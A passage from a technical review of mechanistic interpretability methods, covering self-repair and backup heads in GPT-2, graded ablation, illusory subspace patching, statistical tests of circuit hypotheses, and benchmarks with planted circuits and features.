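In the intact network, $b$ and $n$ have the same activation and the same ablation effect. They also have the same gradient, because the factor $1-q$ is zero. Any score built from these quantities ranks them equally.

To separate them, Gong and colleagues first ablate each candidate $u$ in the intact model and record the change in the output scores, $\delta z_u$. They then remove the set of main heads, $S$, and treat the damaged model as the new baseline. Ablating each candidate again gives a second change, $\delta z_{u\mid S}$. The candidate's score is the growth in its effect,

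$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u\mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures how strongly a change in the scores shifts the model's next-word probabilities. The subtraction matters because some heads have large effects whether or not the main heads are present. For GPT-2 small's 141 remaining heads, the method takes 284 evaluations of the model on the sample prompts. It also captures backups that respond only when several main heads are missing, which a search through pairs would overlook.

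The ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.941. The best score computed on the intact model had an AUC of 0.665, and ranking by effect size after removing the name movers, without the subtraction, gave 0.758. As a control, the team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did similar damage at similar depth. With the 16 best-matched sets in place of the name movers, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the method was not just responding to damage in general.

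An AUC of 0.941 somewhat overstates the method's performance, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups largely by how they responded to the removal of the name movers. A score close to their original criterion reaches 0.971. In a second experiment that doesn't rely on these labels, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact run, so that they couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the eight known backups were held fixed and 0.27 ± 0.37 for eight random heads.

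The evidence from elsewhere is more modest. The ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve held-out tests covering four mechanisms, but the average agreement was only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match. On eight further models, the team used the method to complete circuits of induction heads. Its choices beat random heads on all eight, but they beat a stronger control, each model's next-strongest induction heads, on only five, close to the four expected by chance.

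The method also needs the researcher to supply the main heads. In the example with units A and B, neither stands out, so the researcher has no obvious set to remove first. Trying every pair is feasible for GPT-2 small, whose 144 heads make 10,296 pairs, but the 24,576 latents in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit would make about 302 million.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that backups switch on at all. They argue that other units always respond to a given unit in proportion to its signal, and that ablating the unit only makes this response visible.

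They tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two core neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers did not delete a core neuron's activation but set it to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta,$$

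where $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the statement and on its partner, and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the statement's own. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves the neuron alone. A dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron its partner's value.

They then measured how much a later unit $r$ contributed to the correct verdict at each dose, and proposed that the contribution follows a straight line:

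$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay. For example, a counterweight with $\mathrm{own}_r = -0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1$ contributes −1.5 in the intact model, so it works against the verdict. At dose 0 it contributes −0.5. Someone who compared only these two points would see a rise of 1.0 and call it repair, but the unit's response to the core neuron is the same throughout.

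Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Sixty-eight of the 81 later units had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

Ordinary ablation also gives a dose, but the researcher doesn't choose it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which is well past full reversal. On the false statement it gives a dose of +2, which doubles the signal the ablation was meant to remove. A researcher who used only false statements might see the verdict grow stronger and conclude that the neuron works against it. Setting the neuron to the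 pair's average, 2, would give a dose of 0 on both statements. With real data, using one average for the whole dataset gives a nonzero dose on many pairs.

The two accounts of self-repair are more similar than they sound. In the example from Gong and colleagues, the backup contributes $1-q$. If $q$ could vary continuously, this contribution would follow a straight line that happens to reach zero in the intact network. A backup that contributed nothing until the main signal fell below some level would give a bent line, and Ahmad and colleagues found no clear bend between doses of 1 and −1. Their evidence comes mainly from one task, measured at a single word position, and from units whose output vocabulary is clearly about truth or falsity. Three of the ten GPT-2 heads didn't follow the line. "Counterweight" is also an odd term for the GPT-2 backups, because their direct contribution already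 favoured the correct name before any ablation. Under either account, a researcher needs to measure a unit at least twice, once with the main signal intact and once with it reduced.

### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Patching can also make an unused part of a network look important. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units have activations $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit records the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, and the third carries $x$ to the output.

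Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in activations from a run where the input was 5, but only along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. The runs differ along this direction because of $h_1$, but the patch spreads the difference over both units, raising each by 2. The hidden activations change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the network's output for an input of 5, even though $h_3$, the only unit that normally carries the signal, hasn't changed.

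They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to train a direction for name order at each of two sites. One was the MLP in layer 8, which processes each word position separately. Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little. The other site was the residual stream after layer 8, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

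| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction, minus the part that the next step can't read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Makelov and colleagues found that the learned direction in the MLP lost most of its effect when they removed a component that has no influence on the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model. When they replaced the layer's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so a positive result from patching a learned direction in this layer is weak evidence about what the trained layer does.

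### The reply and the remaining dispute

Wu and colleagues object that the subtraction in the second row of the table would also reject a genuine direction. In the small network, everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the signal. When Wu and colleagues remove the part of that direction that can't affect the output and patch along the rest, the output moves from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the direction's full effect.

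This result depends on whether the researcher rescales the direction left after the subtraction. That direction is shorter than one unit, so patching along it without rescaling shrinks the effect. Rescaling it to unit length first brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code does rescale and expect this to make the loss larger, but in this example it removes the loss. The misleading direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling. Without rescaling, it keeps 40%, twice as much as the genuine one. Because the small network has only one output, only one hidden direction can affect it, and the subtraction cannot distinguish the two cases, so the dispute has to be settled with evidence from GPT-2.

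Wu and colleagues regard the MLP direction as a null result because it switched the answer in only about 4% of cases. They add that a large percentage change in preference can mean very little when the model was nearly indifferent beforehand. But GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and a reduction of 46.7% would bring that down to roughly 6 or 7 to 1. That is a substantial effect for one direction in one layer, even if it seldom switches the answer.

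Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. To change a recalled fact, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Training may therefore have found a direction that only produces one particular answer.

The deeper disagreement is over what counts as part of the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel out, as in the small network, where $(1, 1, 0)$ raises the output by 4 and $(1, -1, 0)$ lowers it by 4. But they think this is unlikely in GPT-2, because their argument implies that a suitable direction exists in almost every MLP between two communicating parts, whatever its weights. Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and see these directions as facts about distributed representations.

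Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a way to measure the disagreement. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In six small models, patching directions trained by DAS to favour the desired answer had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At one word of a film review, copying the whole activation had 9% of the effect of swapping the entire input, while copying the learned direction had 86%. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers changed only the training goal, so that directions were trained to match the network's own effect instead of producing the largest one.

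So the training goal explains much of the excess, but a direction that exceeds the whole isn't necessarily false. The residual-stream direction in the table also exceeds the whole (140.7% against 123.6%), and Makelov and colleagues have good independent evidence that the model uses that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz say their comparison distinguishes where an intervention succeeds from the route the network takes on its own, without deciding which a researcher should report.

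Trained directions exploit dormant pathways when a model has them. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in pretrained models that were silent on every benchmark prompt. On a task about gender, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes then depended mainly on the planted pathways. It is unknown how many such pathways ordinary models contain. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds that such pathways can be harmless, but can also undermine claims about the natural mechanism and set up dormant changes in the model's behaviour. Dormant changes matter even to a developer who only wants to control the output, because the control can seem to work until the changes appear.

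### Before a null result counts against a claim

If ablating a single unit has no effect, the unit may be irrelevant, but it's also possible that another unit does the same job, that the unit supplies only a small share of a large signal, or that the ablation was done at the wrong strength. Researchers should therefore ablate the likely substitutes together, such as the heads at the top of a conditional ranking. They should compare the result with ablations of random groups of the same size, because removing more of a network does more damage regardless of what the removed parts do.

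The researcher also needs a positive control of the same kind as the claimed structure. Ablating one powerful head would show that the code works, but not that the procedure can detect a signal with backups. GPT-2's name movers are a better control because they have backups. A suitable procedure should find a small effect from ablating the three main heads and a much larger one from ablating the eight backups too. Quirke's transfer test lacked a positive control this close to the claimed structure.

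Finally, the researcher should state the smallest effect that the test could reliably have detected. For a conventional test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, this is about 2.8 standard errors. Suppose the claim is that the 100 units in the earlier example supply at least 1 point of the margin, and ablating them all produces a drop of 0.05. With a standard error of 0.1, the 95% interval runs from −0.15 to 0.25, which is clear evidence against the claim. With a standard error of 0.5, the interval runs from −0.93 to 1.03, which includes 1, so the result doesn't rule out the claim.

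Tanyel and Ayvaz report 4,300 sites where patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect. The upper limit of the interval for that effect was typically 0.1% of the effect of swapping the entire input, which rules out all but a tiny net effect at those sites on those prompts. Two directions within an activation could still have effects that cancel.

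## Joint tests on networks whose structure is known

A null result at one of those sites is a correct rejection if the network doesn't use the site and a false negative if it does, and in a trained language model nobody knows which it is. Researchers need claims they know to be true to measure a test's sensitivity, and claims they know to be false to measure its false-pass rate. They usually substitute circuits found by hand, but Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that these circuits may be wrong.

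One way to know a network's structure is to write the network instead of training it. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues, takes a program in a small language called RASP and produces the weights of a transformer that runs it. The program determines what each component does, so researchers know the circuit before any experiment.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) was an early direct test of a joint requirement. It used two compiled networks, one that reverses a short sequence and one that computes the proportion of x's in its input. It also tested four circuits that other researchers had found in trained transformers: the indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and an induction circuit and a docstring circuit in smaller models. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python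 function.

### Equivalence, independence and minimality

Let $M$ be the model, $C$ the circuit, $\bar C$ everything outside it, and $s$ the score on one input. Shi and colleagues ran a circuit alone by replacing the signals on all other connections, usually with activations from a similar prompt. In the greater-than task, for example, the similar prompt had the year 1901 in place of 1973.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit does the task as well as the model. The null hypothesis is that each beats the other about equally often:

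$$H_0: \left|P\bigl(s(C) > s(M)\bigr) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < 0.1.$$

The independence test checks whether anything relevant to the task remains outside the circuit. Under the null hypothesis, $s(\bar C)$ is statistically independent of $s(M)$ across inputs. Shi and colleagues measured the dependence between the two scores, then shuffled the model's scores many times to estimate how much dependence would arise by chance.

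The minimality test checks whether the circuit contains connections it doesn't need. Let $\delta(e)$ be the average change in the score when connection $e$ is removed. To learn how large this change is for a useless connection, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and removed one of the path's new connections, repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times. The null hypothesis is that $\delta(e)$ exceeds more than 90% of these random changes. The circuit fails if this hypothesis is rejected for even one connection after correcting for the number tested.

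All three tests used a significance level of 5%. The table shows the verdicts, the share of inputs on which the circuit outperformed the model, and the p-value for independence.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled, proportion | Pass (identical output) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Compiled, reversal | Pass (identical output) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
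| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |

If a circuit must pass all three tests, both compiled circuits are accepted and the other four are rejected. The docstring circuit's single pass is doubtful, because Shi and colleagues count it as a failure in an appendix, where they report that fewer than half of the circuit's connections differ significantly from random ones. In the caption of their results table, they also describe a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, which would reverse the verdicts, but in the text they treat a retained null as a pass.

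### Passing by default

In each test the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes unless there is enough evidence against it. Berger's fabric buyer used the null hypothesis that the fabric was bad, so the significance level limited the chance of accepting a bad fabric. Here the significance level limits the chance that a test rejects a circuit that meets the test's standard, and nothing limits the chance of accepting a bad circuit.

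A circuit that beats the model on 2 of 10 prompts passes the equivalence test, with a p-value of 0.18. At 20 of 100 prompts, the same proportion, the p-value is far below 0.05 and the circuit fails. A researcher can therefore get a pass by collecting less data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

The induction circuit passed the independence test, but its data consisted of only 40 text sequences, so the pass might reflect a weak test. Its measured dependence, rounded to three decimal places, was 0.001, the same as for the indirect-object and docstring circuits, which both failed. These values depend on the scale of the scores, so they aren't strictly comparable.

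The compiled circuits' passes are even less informative. Each circuit's output is identical to the full network's, so neither ever scores higher than the other, and Shi and colleagues note that the equivalence test can't be applied. Taken literally, the formula would give a probability of 0 that the circuit scores higher, and a perfect circuit would fail. The independence test is uninformative too, because a network that always computes its task exactly has the same score on every input, and a constant is independent of everything. Any circuit would pass, including an empty one. Minimality is probably the only test that these two circuits could have failed.

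Even taken at face value, two passes out of two are weak evidence about sensitivity. If the joint sensitivity were about 16%, two true circuits would both pass with probability $0.158^2$, or 2.5%, so 16% is the lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity. Raising that lower end to 90% would take 36 passes in a row. Shi and colleagues did not run the three tests on deliberately wrong circuits in the compiled networks, so their results can't be used to estimate the joint false-pass rate.

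### Rejected circuits that beat random ones

Shi and colleagues also ran two looser tests, in which a circuit passes only if the null hypothesis is rejected. In the first, a circuit had to match the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of random circuits. The docstring and induction circuits met this standard when the random circuits contained 30% of the model's connections, and the indirect-object and greater-than circuits met it even when the random circuits contained 90%.

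The second test required that removing the circuit do more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, and only the docstring circuit failed when the random circuits came from the whole model. This comparison has its own faults, since removing the greater-than or indirect-object circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when Shi and colleagues replaced the removed activations with ones from other prompts, though not when they used zeros.

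Whether rejecting the four circuits was a mistake depends on what their discoverers claimed. If they claimed that each circuit was complete and had no unnecessary connections, the rejections look right in at least two cases, because Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit with little loss. The looser tests suggest that the joint rule produced false negatives if the claim was only that a circuit accounts for much of the model's behavior on its task.

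A true circuit could also fail for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit beats the model and ignores the margin, so a circuit that is always slightly worse than the model fails as badly as one that can't do the task. If some prompts are harder for every part of the network, the circuit's scores will be related to those of the rest of the network, even if the rest can't do the task. The minimality test also counts against circuits with backup components, such as the indirect-object circuit.

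### Checking an interpretation step by step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a joint requirement for larger claims, in which a researcher describes the whole network as a readable program. The researcher splits the network and the program into matching steps, and supplies one function that translates activations into the program's symbols and another that translates them back. Four axioms must then hold on nearly all inputs:

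- **Prefix equivalence:** after the first $i$ steps, the program's state matches the network's translated state.
- **Component equivalence:** step $i$ of the program gives the matching result when it starts from the network's own previous state.
- **Prefix replaceability:** the network's output stays the same when the program replaces its first $i$ steps.
- **Component replaceability:** the output stays the same when the program replaces only step $i$.

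The first and third axioms are needed because small errors in single steps can add up. For each axiom, Palumbo and colleagues report an error $\epsilon$, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval for the share of inputs that violate it. An interpretation therefore needs both few violations and many test inputs to get a low $\epsilon$. A perfect match on their roughly 80,000 test formulas gives an $\epsilon$ of 0.0000374, while a perfect match on 100 formulas would give about 0.03.

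They trained a small transformer to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true, which it did with 99.76% accuracy. They had to work out the network's structure themselves, so the ground truth is weaker than it would be for a compiled program. On their interpretation, the first layer reads the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer test different assignments of true and false to the variables. The network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

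Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simpler one, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list makes the formula true. The other uses a decision tree, in which some assignments can also turn the neuron off.

| Error for the 34 neurons | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state doesn't match | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Output changes after replacement | 0.3% | 1.3% |

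The simple lists preserve the network's output better than the decision trees do, but they are wrong more often about the state of its neurons. A researcher who required only the output to match would therefore choose the lists.

The internal check is also very strict, because one wrong neuron makes the whole state a mismatch. A description that was right about each neuron 99% of the time, independently, would get all 34 right only 71% of the time. The output check is less strict, because one active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable". Comparing whole states is therefore a poor test of structure spread over many units unless the comparison allows a few errors.

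What counts as a match can determine whether an interpretation passes a joint requirement. In the first layer, the error rises from 0.0000374 to 0.849 if "A or B" and "B or A" count as different clauses. The effect is just as large for a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, perhaps the best-understood computation in any trained network. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues concluded that this network represents numbers as sines and cosines and combines them with trigonometric identities. These values are continuous, so an exact comparison needs some rule for treating nearby values as equal. When Palumbo and colleagues treated values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, the interpretation matched perfectly. When they rounded to one decimal place, the error at the second step was 1.

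### Planted circuits in trained networks

Compiled networks also differ from trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features share directions. Gupta and colleagues therefore built InterpBench by training 86 small transformers to implement known circuits, 85 from Tracr programs and one from a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

During training, Gupta and colleagues made matching interchange interventions in the network and the known program, and penalised the network if the outputs differed. Earlier researchers had used this method, but it left the rest of the network free to affect the answer. So Gupta and colleagues also penalised any change in the output when they swapped activations outside the planted circuit. The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary networks.

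The second penalty forces the computation into chosen components, which makes the circuit known but excludes structure spread over the rest of the network. The guarantee also covers only the kind of intervention used in training. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, components outside the planted circuits affected the output. They accept that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable.

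Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used ten of these networks to study faithfulness, a common causal score for circuits. To measure it, they replaced every signal outside the circuit and checked how closely the output probabilities still matched the full model's. They also made altered copies of each planted circuit by swapping some of its components for others, from a single component up to 75% of them, while keeping the circuit the same size. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with higher faithfulness reproduces fewer of the model's answers on new prompts.

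| Replacement for signals outside the circuit | Misranked pairs of planted circuit and altered copy, median network | Range over ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts | 2% | 0 to 9% |
| Average activations | 1% | 0 to 16% |
| Zeros | 25% | 0 to 77% |

The planted circuits reproduced 97 to 100% of the models' answers, so the planted circuit is usually the one ranked too low in a misranked pair. In one network, zeroing misranked 72% of the pairs, and the circuit it ranked higher in those pairs reproduced on average 61 percentage points fewer answers than the other.

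The comparison somewhat favours replacement with activations from other prompts, because Geng and colleagues also used that method to count reproduced answers. The planted circuits are also less certain under zeroing. Even so, the results show that a causal test's error rate depends on the replacement used. A joint rule that required a circuit to beat its altered copies under all three replacements would reject many planted circuits.

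The problem extends beyond planted circuits. Geng and colleagues also compared circuits that four automatic search methods had found in ordinary language models, using activations from other prompts. In 13 to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that reproduced fewer answers had the higher faithfulness score.

Another recent benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), compares methods for finding circuits and variables on four tasks and five models. The competition built on it scored circuits by faithfulness and variables by the effect of interventions (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025), so high scores don't establish that a method found the true structure. Entries that dropped components with unstable contributions did well at finding circuits, which is some evidence that stability helps select components with real effects. Nonlinear methods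 did well at finding variables, but flexible maps can also succeed on random networks.

### Planted features

Researchers can test SAEs on artificial activations made by adding together known feature directions. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three types of SAE explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth recovered them nearly perfectly in one of two versions of the data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found the same gap between reconstruction and feature recovery on more realistic data, where features are correlated and some occur only when a broader one does. One type of SAE improved its reconstruction without learning the true features.

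In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used such data to check the tests themselves. He trained 35 SAEs on activations with 16,384 known features and added a perfect SAE built from 4,096 of the true directions. One standard test measures how well removing a few latents corrects a classifier that relies on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. The perfect SAE scored lower on this test than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, so it would have failed a pass mark based on the best trained ones.

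Decodability did better. Chanin calculated the rank correlation between each SAE's probing accuracy and how closely its directions matched the true features.

| Concept to decode | Probe uses 1 latent | Probe uses 16 latents |
|---|---|---|
| One planted feature | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Combination of two or three features | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A probe limited to one latent is a worse guide when the concept depends on several features. With 16 latents, the probe becomes a good guide to these concepts, but the easier single-feature task separates the SAEs less well because nearly all of them exceed 99% accuracy. This is evidence that a test should allow as many units as the claim involves. But the numbers are correlations across SAEs and do not measure how often a true claim passes.

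### The missing error rates

None of these studies reports how often a planted distributed or context-dependent structure passes a joint requirement. Chanin's combinations of two or three features are the closest case for distributed structure, though each feature still has its own direction. The closest case for context-dependent structure is Makou and colleagues' two-rule networks, where circuit analysis separated the rules in all six cases. With only six cases, the 95% interval for the success rate extends down to 54%. The result also comes from one kind of analysis, on networks selected because ablation had already separated the rules.

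Gupta and colleagues suggest planting circuits in subspaces instead of whole attention heads, and training each network to run several circuits. With these extensions, researchers could plant a signal in one head, in two interchangeable heads, or across a hundred units, and plant another whose role depends on the context. For each kind of signal, they would need several dozen independently trained networks, along with false claims that resemble the true ones, such as a claim about a direction that carries the right information but has no effect. They should record every test's result for every claim, so that others can see whether the tests fail on the same claims.
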